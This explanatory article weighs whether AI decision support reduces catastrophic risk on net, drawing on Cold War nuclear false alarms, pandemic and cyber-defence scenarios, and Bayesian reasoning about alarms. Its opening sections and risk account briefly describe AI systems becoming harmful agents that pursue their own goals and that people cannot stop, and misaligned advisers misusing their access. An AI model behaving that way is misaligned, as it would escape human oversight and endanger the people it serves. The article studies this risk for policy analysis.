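# Does AI Decision Support Reduce Catastrophic Risk on Net? The Arguments, the Evidence and the Ways to Compare Risks

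## What is being weighed against what

AI decision support is the use of artificial intelligence to inform or recommend a choice that a person or institution then makes. It might reduce catastrophic risk, because many of the worst things that could happen in the next few decades would result from somebody deciding badly, in a hurry or on false information, and better advice might change the decision. But the same AI systems can mislead the people they advise, and they can advise people who want to do harm. As they grow more capable, they may also become harmful agents, which are AI systems that pursue goals of their own in ways that damage people and that people cannot readily stop.

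A Cold War incident shows why AI decision support might reduce catastrophic risk and why it might not. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recounts how, in 1983, the Soviet early-warning satellite system Oko reported an attack that was not happening, and the officer Stanislav Petrov disregarded the report. A more accurate system would not have raised the alarm, but an officer who trusted the system more would have passed the alarm up the chain of command.

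### From a forecast to a delegated decision

"Advice" covers a wide range of arrangements. A health ministry facing an unexplained cluster of pneumonia cases, for example, could use an AI system only for forecasts. The system might give a 15% chance that the disease reaches three more countries within a month, and officials would decide how to respond. In a larger role, the system would rank options, such as testing travellers, closing an airport or waiting for the genetic sequence. It could go further and recommend a single option. It could also draft an order to close the airport that goes out at noon unless somebody objects, so that people approve by default. At the far end, the ministry would delegate the decision, and officials would learn of the closure after it had happened.

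Engineers have drawn scales like this for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) starts its history with the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea machines. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard for systems with human operators, also contains a ten-level scale. At the lower levels, the system offers no assistance, a full set of options, a short list, or one suggestion. At the next levels, it acts once the user approves, or gives the user a limited time to veto. The top four levels all act without asking, and differ only in what they tell the user afterwards. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the chapter's rule is that automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred option, so an AI system could recommend closing the airport but could not close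 it.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe a similar range by the role that the user keeps: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They argue that designers can choose a system's autonomy separately from its capability. Designers could require a very capable system to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended. They also distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, which depends on the tools a system has. A ministry or a military staff can therefore set how often the system must ask separately from what it could do without asking.

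Forecasts, lists and recommendations are clearly decision support, and a delegated decision clearly is not. Approval by default is harder to classify, because a person still nominally makes the decision. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its coding tool approved 97% of requests to run individual commands but rejected 39% of the plans it showed them. Software work is very different from military decision-making, and the company was defending a change that replaced most of those requests with an automated check. Still, the gap between the two figures suggests that people examine a few large choices closely and approve many small ones with little scrutiny. Law does not settle where support ends either. The EU's AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, lists "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions"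 together as outputs of an AI system.

### The catastrophes at issue

A global catastrophe is an event that kills or ruins a large share of humanity, though studies set different thresholds. The narrower term "existential catastrophe" means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Discussion of AI advice focuses mainly on four near-term dangers: nuclear war, engineered pandemics, war between great powers, and attacks on infrastructure such as electricity, water and communications. Any of these could fall short of a global catastrophe, as a regional blackout clearly would.

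Advice can reduce these dangers in different ways. A small number of leaders and their staffs usually decide whether states go to war, so an adviser that corrects their misreading of the other side could in principle stop a war. An engineered pandemic or a cyberattack may begin with someone whom no responsible adviser ever reaches, so decision support has to help others detect it, prepare for it and respond to it.

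AI can also add to catastrophic risk. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that destabilising AI developments could raise the odds of great-power conflict, and that AI systems with the skills of hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. A system that helps a public health agency understand a pathogen has much of the knowledge that an attacker would want.

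### Three entries in one account

Nearly every position on the question fills in the same account:

*net reduction in risk = risk of catastrophes prevented − risk of catastrophes that people cause by using or misusing the AI − risk that the AI becomes a harmful agent*

Each entry is a change in the probability of a catastrophe over some period. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a global catastrophe over twenty years would be 6% without the AI. Good advice removes two percentage points, bad advice and misuse add one, and the danger of a harmful agent adds half a point. The total falls to 5.5%, so the AI has reduced the risk. If the danger of a harmful agent adds two points instead, the total rises to 7%. Two people who agree on everything about crisis advice can therefore disagree about whether the AI reduces the risk on net, because they estimate the danger of a harmful agent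 differently.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) gives an optimistic list of what belongs in the first entry. He expects that an AI far more capable than people, if it shared human aims, could advise on the likely consequences of world-scale decisions, help coordinate efforts to avoid war, and counter new bioweapons. The second entry includes ordinary error as well as malice. A staff that follows a machine's advice when it is wrong shows automation bias, and one that rejects the advice when it is right shows algorithm aversion. Either can waste good advice or worsen a crisis. The third entry covers danger that comes from the system itself, whatever its users intended.

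The Federation of American Scientists, whose study drew on workshops with more than 300 people and on funding from the Future of Life Institute, sorts the wider debate into three camps. Their disagreements fall on different entries:

- People who think the technology is overhyped expect little from the first entry and worry about premature deployment.
- Those who regard AI as a powerful but "normal" technology, comparable to electricity, see large benefits with careful integration. They place most of the danger in the second entry, with overtrusting users, brittle systems and newly capable attackers.
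- The "autonomous power" camp expects systems that may become actors in their own right, and so gives the third entry the most weight.

The last camp also has some of the highest hopes for the first entry. It argues that a system capable enough to steer governments away from war would also be capable enough to be dangerous if its aims were wrong.

That link complicates the subtraction. Giving an adviser access to live intelligence and communications may improve its warnings, but it also gives a misaligned system more information and channels to misuse. Pressing officials to trust its advice means they will act on more of its good warnings and more of its false ones. The Federation of American Scientists raises a similar caution about a standard formula in security analysis, risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. The factors are not independent, since attackers adapt to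 defences, and with very autonomous AI a weakness in oversight could itself create the threat. An estimate of net risk therefore has to compare whole arrangements, each with a given model, level of access and role for the people in charge, rather than combine the benefits of one arrangement with the dangers of another.

### Compared with what, and by when

Whether AI decision support reduces catastrophic risk on net depends on the alternative it is compared with. There are at least three possible alternatives, and the same AI can look safer than one and riskier than another.

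The first is a world with no such AI. That world is not safe either, and Bostrom describes the choice as one "between different risky trajectories". *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) similarly criticises earlier economic work for assuming that a society that stopped developing technology would face no risk. If dangerous technology already exists, people would still have to live with it after development stopped. Bostrom's comparison is broader than the one above, however, because it includes the 170,000 people who die each day from disease, ageing and other causes. Those deaths are not catastrophes as defined here, and including them makes going without AI look much worse.

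The second candidate for comparison is deploying the same AI later. A delay gives researchers time to make the system safer but leaves everyone exposed to existing dangers in the meantime. The third is using narrower AI, such as a forecasting tool or an outbreak monitor with no power to act. If narrow tools can supply most of the useful warnings, the benefit of a general, autonomous system is only the additional harm it prevents, but all of its added risk still counts. Much of the practical disagreement is about whether this third option exists.

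A single government's refusal to use an AI adviser may do little to stop companies or rivals from building one. Its choice may therefore barely change the third entry in the account, in which case the decision depends on the first two. A decision about a treaty that covered every major developer would have to weigh all three. Writers who ask whether a ministry should use such a system and writers who ask whether anyone should build it can reach opposite answers without contradicting each other.

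The period over which risks are compared matters as much as the alternative. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, an earlier version of the same paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) show that faster technological progress can raise risk in the near term and still lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, provided that it brings the world to a safer condition sooner. Their basic result holds when all technology accelerates evenly, and they warn that it does not carry over to speeding up one technology alone. The result therefore does not settle whether AI advice reduces risk, but it does show that a change can raise risk over five years and lower it over a hundred.

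### Risks that accumulate and risks that come with a change

The basic measure for comparing periods is the hazard rate: the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard is the same every year, call it *h*. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − *h*. The chance of getting through *n* years is that number multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

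*1 − (1 − h)ⁿ*

If the hazard is 0.1% a year, the probability of a catastrophe within 100 years is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Adding the yearly risks gives 10%, which is slightly too high because it counts the later years in full even in cases where the catastrophe has already happened. Over ten years, the same hazard gives a probability of about 1%. A risk that is large over a lifetime can therefore look negligible to a government with a four-year term.

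Real hazards change over time, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the general form, in which the chance of surviving to time *t* is *e* raised to the power of minus the cumulative hazard (the hazard summed over time up to *t*). A constant hazard gives the same 9.5%. If the hazard never falls towards zero, an eventual catastrophe is certain, so a very long future depends on the world growing steadily safer. Natural hazards contribute little over a human timescale. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that puts the natural risk of extinction below one in 870,000 a year, which means that humans cause nearly everything that advice could prevent.

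State risk comes from remaining in a dangerous condition, so it grows with the time spent there. Transition risk, or step risk, comes from making a change, and people face it mainly once. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on an effective altruism site, credits the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), though its edit history points to an earlier mention by Nick Beckstead in 2013. The entry gives asteroids as an example of state risk, since without any effort at deflection, a collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029. Living among nuclear-armed states is also a state risk. Making a transition faster or slower does not generally change its total risk, though better preparation may.

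Background risk is the state risk that would remain without the AI under discussion, and decision support is supposed to reduce it. Bostrom compares the choice to deciding whether to have heart surgery. Without the operation, the patient faces a small chance of death each day, and that risk accumulates. The operation carries a much larger immediate chance of death but, if it goes well, gives the patient many more years. Models of optimal timing use this comparison to calculate how long to wait.

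The analogy suits a single launch of a very powerful system better than the gradual spread of AI advisers. Misuse can continue for as long as attackers have access to a system, so it is a state risk that the AI adds. Even the danger of a harmful agent may not come all at once, because each new model could be a new transition. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes an "accumulative" route to catastrophe alongside the usual picture of a sudden, decisive event. Bostrom accepts that there may be no particular moment of launch and treats the single event as a simplification.

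### Why the entries resist a common scale

Three differences between the risks complicate the obvious calculation, which is to multiply the probability of each harm by its severity and add the results. The AI Act similarly defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

Background risk recurs every year, while much of the danger from a harmful agent may come around the time when people build and release a new system. Someone who cares mainly about the next decade will weigh the two risks differently from someone who cares about the next century.

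The probability estimates also rest on evidence of different quality. Estimates of nuclear risk can draw on a record of crises and false alarms, though of few wars. There is no record of past disasters caused by harmful AI agents capable of global catastrophe, so estimates of that risk rely on arguments, forecasts and the behaviour of much weaker systems. A 1% estimate therefore deserves a different degree of confidence for each risk.

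The harms also differ in size. A nuclear war might kill hundreds of millions of people and leave survivors who rebuild, while a harmful agent could, in the worst case, kill everyone. On a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, extinction is the larger loss roughly in proportion to the number of people killed. An impersonal view also counts people who may exist later, so the loss includes every generation that would have followed.

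## The case that better AI judgement prevents catastrophes

Optimists argue that when people misjudge a danger, someone else often has the information that would correct them. An adviser that could find that information and get it to the right person within minutes would prevent some of the harm. The usual examples are the false missile warnings of the late Cold War.

### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) traces the error to test software that simulated an attack and somehow reached the live display. An aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report about 250 missiles, then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away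 from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had seen no launches. Ten fighters had already taken off, although PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that neither the radars nor the satellites showed any sign of an attack.

The alarms of June 1980 came from a faulty chip that cost 46 cents. Hart and Goldwater (1980), two US senators, explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that NORAD constantly sent its other command posts a message to check that the lines worked. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go, and the chip turned some of the zeros into 2s at random. On 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles and, eighteen seconds later, many more. Bomber crews started their engines.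 Within minutes, staff decided the data were false because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers fitted no plausible attack, and different command posts were seeing different figures. The error recurred on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it.

The Soviet alarm of September 1983 came from a sensing error. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that high clouds above a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into a satellite's infrared sensors, which registered it as missile exhaust. The system eventually reported five launches. Petrov disregarded the reports because he reasoned that nobody starts a war with just five missiles.

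How close any of these errors came to causing a war is disputed. Hart and Goldwater deny that the United States was ever close to nuclear war in June 1980. Soviet forces in 1983 expected to retaliate only after warheads had landed, so the alarm alone would probably not have led to a launch. People also caught all three errors without AI. Optimists reply that the next error may come during a confrontation, when officers have less time and more reason to believe it.

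### Four steps where judgement can fail

A government facing a possible attack has to notice that something is happening, assess what it means, choose a response and coordinate with other states. AI could help at each step.

Warning satellites have to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also pick up many things that are not missiles. In 1979, according to Hart and Goldwater, the US command posts held 1,544 routine conferences to evaluate unusual readings, and another 78 to evaluate possible threats to North America. AI could reduce false detections without making the sensors less sensitive. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Other systems could compare a suspected launch with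 the infrared signatures of earlier ones, or find patterns in the readings that point to a broken sensor.

Combining several sensors, known as sensor fusion, helps because each independent reading raises or lowers the odds of an attack by a further factor. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given night is one in a million, and a satellite alarm is a thousand times more likely during an attack than on a quiet night. After an alarm, the chance of an attack is still only about one in a thousand. If radars that would catch 99% of real attacks then show nothing, it falls to about one in 100,000. A computer can do this calculation instantly, while an officer under pressure is unlikely to do it well. The calculation is valid only if the sensors do not share a fault.

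However, the remedies for the Cold War errors were mostly simple. NORAD changed the format of its test message and told the duty officer at Strategic Air Command to compare NORAD's data with the direct feed from the sensors. Forden and colleagues infer that the Soviet Union assigned another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a different angle. Neither remedy needed machine learning, so the benefit of AI at this step has to come mainly from catching faults that engineers have not foreseen, and a model trained on past data may struggle with those too.

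The assessing step involves judging what the other side intends. In autumn 1983, Soviet leaders worried that a planned NATO exercise, Able Archer, was cover for an invasion. An adviser could have compared the preparations with those for earlier exercises, listed the steps an invasion would require that were not being taken, and estimated the probability of each explanation. Researchers can score such forecasts on ordinary political questions, but testing them on nuclear crises is harder because there have been so few. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, warns that a system trained on other crises might miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one.

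Time is the main constraint on choosing a response. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, writes that a US leader may have less than 20 minutes after a launch is detected. Faster analysis could leave more of that time for thought, but only if governments do not use the time saved to respond sooner. Higgins argues that AI should support the decision without necessarily speeding it up.

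AI could also help people make better decisions by testing their plans long before a crisis. Podvig (2023) notes in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* that the operators' checklists in 1980 had no entry for a display whose readings made no sense, so they kept following procedures written for real attacks. A model could test a draft checklist against thousands of strange combinations of readings and identify which ones would lead to a needless alert. It could also take the adversary's view and identify which steps in a plan would look like preparations for a first strike. Mistakes in this work do much less harm than mistakes during an alert, because staff have months to check the results.

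The coordinating step depends on whether states can trust one another to keep an agreement. A government may refuse to limit its weapons because it cannot tell whether a rival is cheating. Better monitoring would make more agreements possible, and Messmer lists treaty verification among the promising uses of AI. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the United States already uses AI to detect illicit nuclear activities by analysing large amounts of data from different sources. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that verifying and enforcing treaties on AI itself would make many forms of cooperation more likely. Training the most advanced models may continue to require large computing clusters, which inspectors can monitor fairly easily, although more efficient algorithms could weaken that check.

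AI could also help with the negotiations. Two delegations negotiating dozens of issues cannot examine every possible package, but a model could search for trades in which each side gives up what it values least. However, the delegations would have to tell the model what they value, and each would worry about who else could see that information.

### An outbreak and a network

For pandemics, much of the potential benefit is speed. Suppose someone releases an engineered virus, and infections double every four days from a single case. Doctors in several cities each see a few unusual pneumonias, but nobody connects them until day 40, when about 1,000 people are infected. A system that combines hospital records, genetic sequences and sewage samples from all the cities might detect the pattern on day 28, when about 130 people are infected. The outbreak would then be an eighth of the size, which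 contact tracers might be able to handle. Officials would lose this advantage if they took twelve days to believe the warning.

They would have reason to hesitate. If the system watches 500 cities and raises a false alarm in each on one day in a thousand, it will produce about 180 false alarms a year, while a real engineered outbreak might come once in several decades. The system would therefore need a cheap second test, such as sequencing a few samples, before anybody closed an airport. AI could also help prevent the release by checking orders for custom-made DNA. Comparing an order with a list of known dangerous sequences can miss one that an attacker has rewritten, but a model that predicts what a sequence does might catch it.

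In cyber defence, AI can find weaknesses in software before attackers do. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the same ability may help attackers exploit weaknesses faster, so the benefit depends on who uses it first and how quickly they act. Suppose a water company's control software has 20 exploitable flaws, and attackers have a 5% chance of finding each one in a given year. If the flaws are independent, the attackers have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one. If the company uses AI to find and repair 15 of the flaws, that chance falls to 23%. If the attackers have the same tool and it doubles their chance per flaw to 10%, their chance of finding at least one is 41% with the repairs, still below the original 64%, and 88% without them.

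The Federation of American Scientists recommends delaying or restricting broad access to capabilities that favour attackers while strengthening the use of AI in defence. Stronger defence also matters for nuclear risk, because an intruder in a warning network could deliberately create a false alarm. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, mention the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems as one area where the Pentagon is making progress with AI.

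### What a far more capable adviser might add

In the most ambitious version of the case, the adviser is an aligned superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task and shares their aims. Bostrom hopes such an AI could help prevent wars. He also thinks the existential risk people face without it seems likely to increase as other powerful technologies emerge. If so, good advice would become more valuable over time.

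McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, asks which dangers an aligned superintelligence would reduce. He takes his probabilities from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 per century and gives a similar figure for climate change. His estimates for new technologies are much higher, including about 1 in 30 this century for engineered pandemics. McAleese calculates a combined chance of about 8% for all the dangers from new technologies other than AI. He argues that people may not be competent enough to develop these technologies safely on their own, and that an aligned superintelligence would make them more likely to succeed.

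On these figures, preventing nuclear war contributes little to the reduction in existential risk. It contributes far more to reducing the risk of global catastrophe, which includes events that humanity would survive. McAleese's numbers also do not support haste in every case. If only the dangers that accumulate each year counted, he would favour delaying superintelligence, because a year of safety research would reduce risk by much more than a year of waiting would add. Both writers' arguments depend heavily on the assumption that the system is aligned, while the case for weaker advisory tools depends on it less.

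### How much of the hazard advice could remove

A simple calculation, with numbers chosen only for illustration, shows what the optimistic case needs. Suppose the hazard of a global catastrophe is 0.5% a year and half of it runs through misjudgement. AI advice is present in 40% of those cases, and it is corrective in half of the cases where it is present, meaning that it changes a decision that would otherwise have led to catastrophe. The share of the hazard that advice removes is

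*0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1*

The annual risk of catastrophe falls by a tenth, from 0.5% to 0.45%. Over a century, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from about 39% to about 36%. That would be a large benefit for a set of advisory tools, but most of the danger would remain.

Changing one factor at a time shows what limits the benefit:

| Version of the example | Share of the hazard removed |
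|---|---|
| Original numbers | 10% |
| Advice present in only 10% of cases of misjudgement | 2.5% |
| Advice present in every case of misjudgement | 25% |
| Advice corrective whenever it is present | 20% |
| Advice always present and always corrective | 50% |

With the original numbers, the benefit is limited most by how often advice is present. Making the adviser infallible would double the benefit, while having an imperfect adviser in every case would multiply it by two and a half. The assumption that advice is present 40% of the time may be too high for nuclear decisions. Scharre and Depp say that integrating AI into nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Advice may also be missing where it matters most, since a reckless leader is less likely than a careful one to ask for it.

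An accurate assessment is not enough to stop a false alarm, as the alarm of 3 June 1980 shows. In Podvig's reconstruction, NORAD reported at 2:28 a.m. that no sensor had detected an attack, and at 2:40 it assessed the information as false. At 2:49, a duty officer at the Pentagon nevertheless escalated to a conference that could bring in the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and an airborne command post took off over the Pacific. Hart and Goldwater describe the escalation as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but Podvig finds this explanation "way too generous". Whatever the reason, the correct answer was available for more than twenty minutes before the procedure ended. A better model would not have helped much unless the officers had been ready to act on its answer.

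The calculation also counts only the benefits of advice. If bad advice or misuse added 0.05 percentage points of risk a year, that would cancel the whole benefit.

### Error and conflict

A more basic objection to the first factor in the calculation, the share of the hazard that comes from misjudgement, is that many catastrophes come from conflicting aims. Two governments can understand each other perfectly and still want the same territory, and a terrorist who releases a virus may have made no factual error. The National Security Archive notes that nuclear hostilities were more likely to emerge from a political and military confrontation, such as the Cuban crisis of 1962, than from a surprise attack. If misjudgement accounts for only a fifth of the hazard, the same advice removes 4% of the hazard instead of 10%.

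The best reply is that conflicting aims alone do not usually explain a war. Both sides lose something by fighting, so there is normally some settlement that both would prefer. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 units, the first would win a war with a probability of 60%, and each would lose the equivalent of 10 units by fighting. The first state can expect 50 units from a war and the second can expect 30, so any division that gives the first between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than fighting. Now suppose the second state wrongly believes that its own chance of winning is 65%. It expects 55 units from a war and will not accept less, while the first state still insists on at least 50. No settlement can satisfy both, although neither state's aims have changed. A deal would become possible again if both sides believed an adviser that corrected the second state's estimate.

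States can also fail to reach a settlement when neither is mistaken. A state that is growing stronger may promise not to demand more later, and its rival may rightly doubt the promise. AI-assisted verification could help with the parts of a promise that inspectors can observe, such as the number of missiles a state keeps, but it could not verify a future government's intentions. Even useful monitoring requires states to agree to it first, and Su and colleagues describe poor relations and a general lack of trust between nuclear-armed states as fundamental obstacles to multilateral efforts.

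Conflict also makes errors more dangerous. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of the early scepticism about the 1979 alarm to low tensions at the time. The political scientist Scott Sagan, in work summarised by the National Security Archive, argues that serious tensions with Moscow could have made officials jumpier and led them to launch bombers or do something worse. A crisis that begins over incompatible aims can therefore end in catastrophe because of a misreading, and better advice could prevent the misreading even if it didn't resolve the dispute.

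This reply works for governments that want to survive, but not for a group that wants mass death, because there is no settlement to find and better judgement would only make the group more effective.

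## The case that AI advice adds near-term dangers of its own

Many specialists in arms control and security think AI could make a catastrophe more likely within a few years, even if no system ever pursues goals of its own. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that neither elected leaders nor autocrats will hand a launch decision to a machine, but that AI worsens the conditions in which they decide. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired US lieutenant general, accepts that AI could improve early warning and treaty monitoring. He still concludes that the harm from much faster nuclear decisions, or from less human involvement in them, would probably outweigh the benefits.

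### Less time to decide

Leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and consider a response. According to AI Frontiers, hypersonic glide weapons cut that to under 10 minutes. These weapons are not much faster than ballistic missiles, but AI-enabled guidance helps them manoeuvre around sensors, so defenders detect them late.

A hypothetical example compares this with the time an AI adviser could save. Suppose a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive, warning staff need five minutes to assess it, and orders take another five to reach the forces. Leaders then have 15 minutes to decide. An AI that cuts the assessment to two minutes gives them 18. If a rival then fields a weapon that sensors detect only ten minutes before impact, leaders have three minutes to decide, even with the faster assessment.

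Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms-control official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, hopes that faster detection would give a president time for a more prudent decision. On these numbers, an AI adviser does add time, but far less than the weapon removes. However, the weapon's guidance is not decision support, and a government that refused an AI adviser would still lose those minutes. This part of the argument counts more against military AI in general than against AI advice.

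One objection to fast advice is that delay can be useful. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a February 2026 roundtable of more than 60 specialists, where one panellist argued that slow responses help to calm a crisis because they give diplomats time to talk. AI Frontiers notes that many of the most dangerous US options in the Cuban missile crisis came up in the first days, and that officials later dropped them. A model that produced polished versions of those options within the first hour would present them before officials had scrutinised them closely. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, adds that commanders under pressure may choose from a list of AI-generated options that leaves out more creative solutions.

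If one state acts on its assessments within two minutes, its rival has reason to act just as quickly. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* questions what human control would mean once people had to rely on AI to keep up.

The conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 came close to that condition. Su and colleagues describe an Indian strike on an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres, using BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think such short warning gives Pakistan a strong incentive to automate more of its response. Faster software might not have helped much, since a radar track does not show whether a missile's warhead is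 nuclear.

Conventional war already moves at a similar pace. US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, or about one every four minutes, and used AI to analyse intelligence and find targets. Agahi cites a strike on a school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning about acting on poorly verified assessments. The campaign's use of AI does not establish that AI caused that error.

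### What an alarm is worth

Because nuclear attacks are so rare, a more accurate warning system makes an alarm less convincing than people might expect. Take an illustrative system that detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 days, or about once in 27 years. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. In a million days there would be, on average, one attack and 100 false alarms, so an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real. In symbols, with *p* for the daily chance of an attack, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the daily chance of a false alarm, the probability that an alarm is real is approximately

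*pd ÷ (pd + f)*

If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, the million days would contain ten of them, and the chance that an alarm is real would rise only to about 9%. For an alarm to be as likely real as false, the system could raise no more than about one false alarm in 2,700 years.

The tenfold improvement is still valuable, because each false alarm is a chance for disaster, but it can mislead people. An officer who knows that the system errs only once in 270 years may think an alarm is almost certainly real, when ten out of eleven are false. How strongly people defer to the system therefore matters as much as how accurate it is. If officers would have acted on one false alarm in 1,000 with the old system, and would act on one in 50 with the new one, the risk of a mistaken launch doubles even though false alarms are ten times rarer.

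The result also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. In a severe crisis with a one in 1,000 chance of attack each day, an alarm from the original system would be real about 91% of the time. But leaders have to estimate that chance themselves. If they wrongly believe they are in such a crisis, they will be 91% confident in an alarm that has only a 1% chance of being real.

Austin Long, a nuclear policy specialist at MIT, is less worried. In a background paper for the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable, he judges that the risk of a false alarm from AI is probably modest compared with the risk from today's semi-automated systems. That is plausible if officers keep the same checks and scepticism when the new system arrives.

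Nobody could confirm the improvement by watching the system work. To be 95% confident that false alarms come less than once in 100,000 days, engineers would need about 300,000 days without one, which is more than 800 years. They could replay old sensor data much faster, but this tests the system only on conditions already recorded.

The training data are also uneven. Long points out that early-warning models can draw on extensive records of past missile launches. But there are no examples of a nuclear missile attack on a nuclear-armed state, and few nuclear crises to learn from. Developers could generate artificial crises, but a model trained on those would learn its designers' assumptions about how leaders behave. Software may therefore be good at recognising a missile launch but poor at judging whether it is a test, an accident or the start of a war.

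### When everyone consults the same model

Governments protect themselves against error by seeking several opinions. Suppose three agencies each misread a rival's intentions 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three will be wrong in only one case in 1,000. If they all rely on the same AI model, and it is wrong 10% of the time, all three may be wrong in one case in ten, and their agreement will still look like confirmation.

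Differences between sources have exposed faults before. In June 1980, staff at US command posts grew suspicious partly because their displays showed different numbers. If each post had used the same model to interpret the same faulty message, the numbers might have matched. Buying models from several companies would help less than it seems if those models were trained on much the same text. Two rival states' AI advisers could also make the same mistake, each overestimating the other state's readiness to attack.

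Shanahan describes a related problem, in which an error passes from one system to the next. An image-recognition model might mistake a fuel truck for a missile launcher, a language model might include the launcher in an intelligence summary, and a planning tool might then recommend a higher state of alert. The official who receives the recommendation may not know that AI was involved. Shanahan therefore wants explicit disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options. A government could also keep at least one group of analysts who work without the model, so that their agreement with it would be independent evidence.

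### Forces that can no longer hide

Nuclear deterrence depends on a state's ability to strike back after absorbing an attack, known as assured retaliation or second-strike capability. States protect this ability by hiding some of their weapons on submarines and mobile launchers. Shanahan calls using AI to find and track these weapons especially destabilising, because a state that fears losing them has a reason to use them first.

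Small gains in tracking mobile missile launchers can greatly increase the chance that a first strike destroys all of them. Suppose a state has 40 launchers, and an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. On average four survive, and the chance that none survives is only 1.5%. If the attacker's success rate rises to 99%, the chance that none survives is 67%. China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700, by AI Frontiers' count, because a few surviving warheads are enough, but better tracking could leave it with none.

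The threatened state can build more missiles, spread them out or plan to launch on warning of an attack, before the incoming warheads land. Su and colleagues cite Chinese research on fears in Beijing and Moscow that US technology will be able to track mobile launchers. They also cite a report from a US weapons laboratory that recommends mobile land-based missiles in case better sensors expose American submarines. Launch on warning is the most dangerous of these responses because a false alarm could lead directly to nuclear war.

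The threat does not have to be real to have these effects. Rivals can count ships and missiles, but they cannot easily inspect each other's software, so they may assume the worst. AI Frontiers cites the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the 1950s, when Americans believed in Soviet advantages that did not exist. It argues that an AI race could be more intense because leaders equate falling slightly behind with losing altogether. A government that thinks this way is likely to deploy an AI adviser before it has finished testing it.

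The benefits of monitoring are hard to get without this threat, because a system that can count mobile launchers for a treaty can already do much of what is required to find them for a strike. Vaddi suggests that if conventional weapons waiting nearby could destroy mobile launchers, the United States might need fewer nuclear warheads, which could help arms control. But the country that owns the launchers would see this as preparation for a first strike. It is also uncertain how far tracking will improve, because hidden forces can use better decoys and change their movements.

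### Eight uses in nuclear systems

Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable identified eight uses of AI in nuclear systems with very different risks, and rejected a simple choice between being for or against AI in those systems. The table combines their views with those in Long's paper and the organisation's policy options.

| Use | What AI might do | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
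| Research and development | Simulate explosions, ageing and safety | Possibly less risky |
| Situation monitoring | Combine intelligence and early-warning data | Could improve analysis or add accidental errors |
| Decision-making | Advise the president and commanders | Potentially extreme risk |
| Planning | Draft and check operational and targeting plans | Towards the less risky end, in Long's view |
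| Communications | Route messages and restore broken links | Lower risk, in Long's view |
| Diagnostics and maintenance | Predict equipment faults | Among the lower-risk uses |
| Force management | Support training, logistics and deployments | Modest or negligible added risk, in Long's view |
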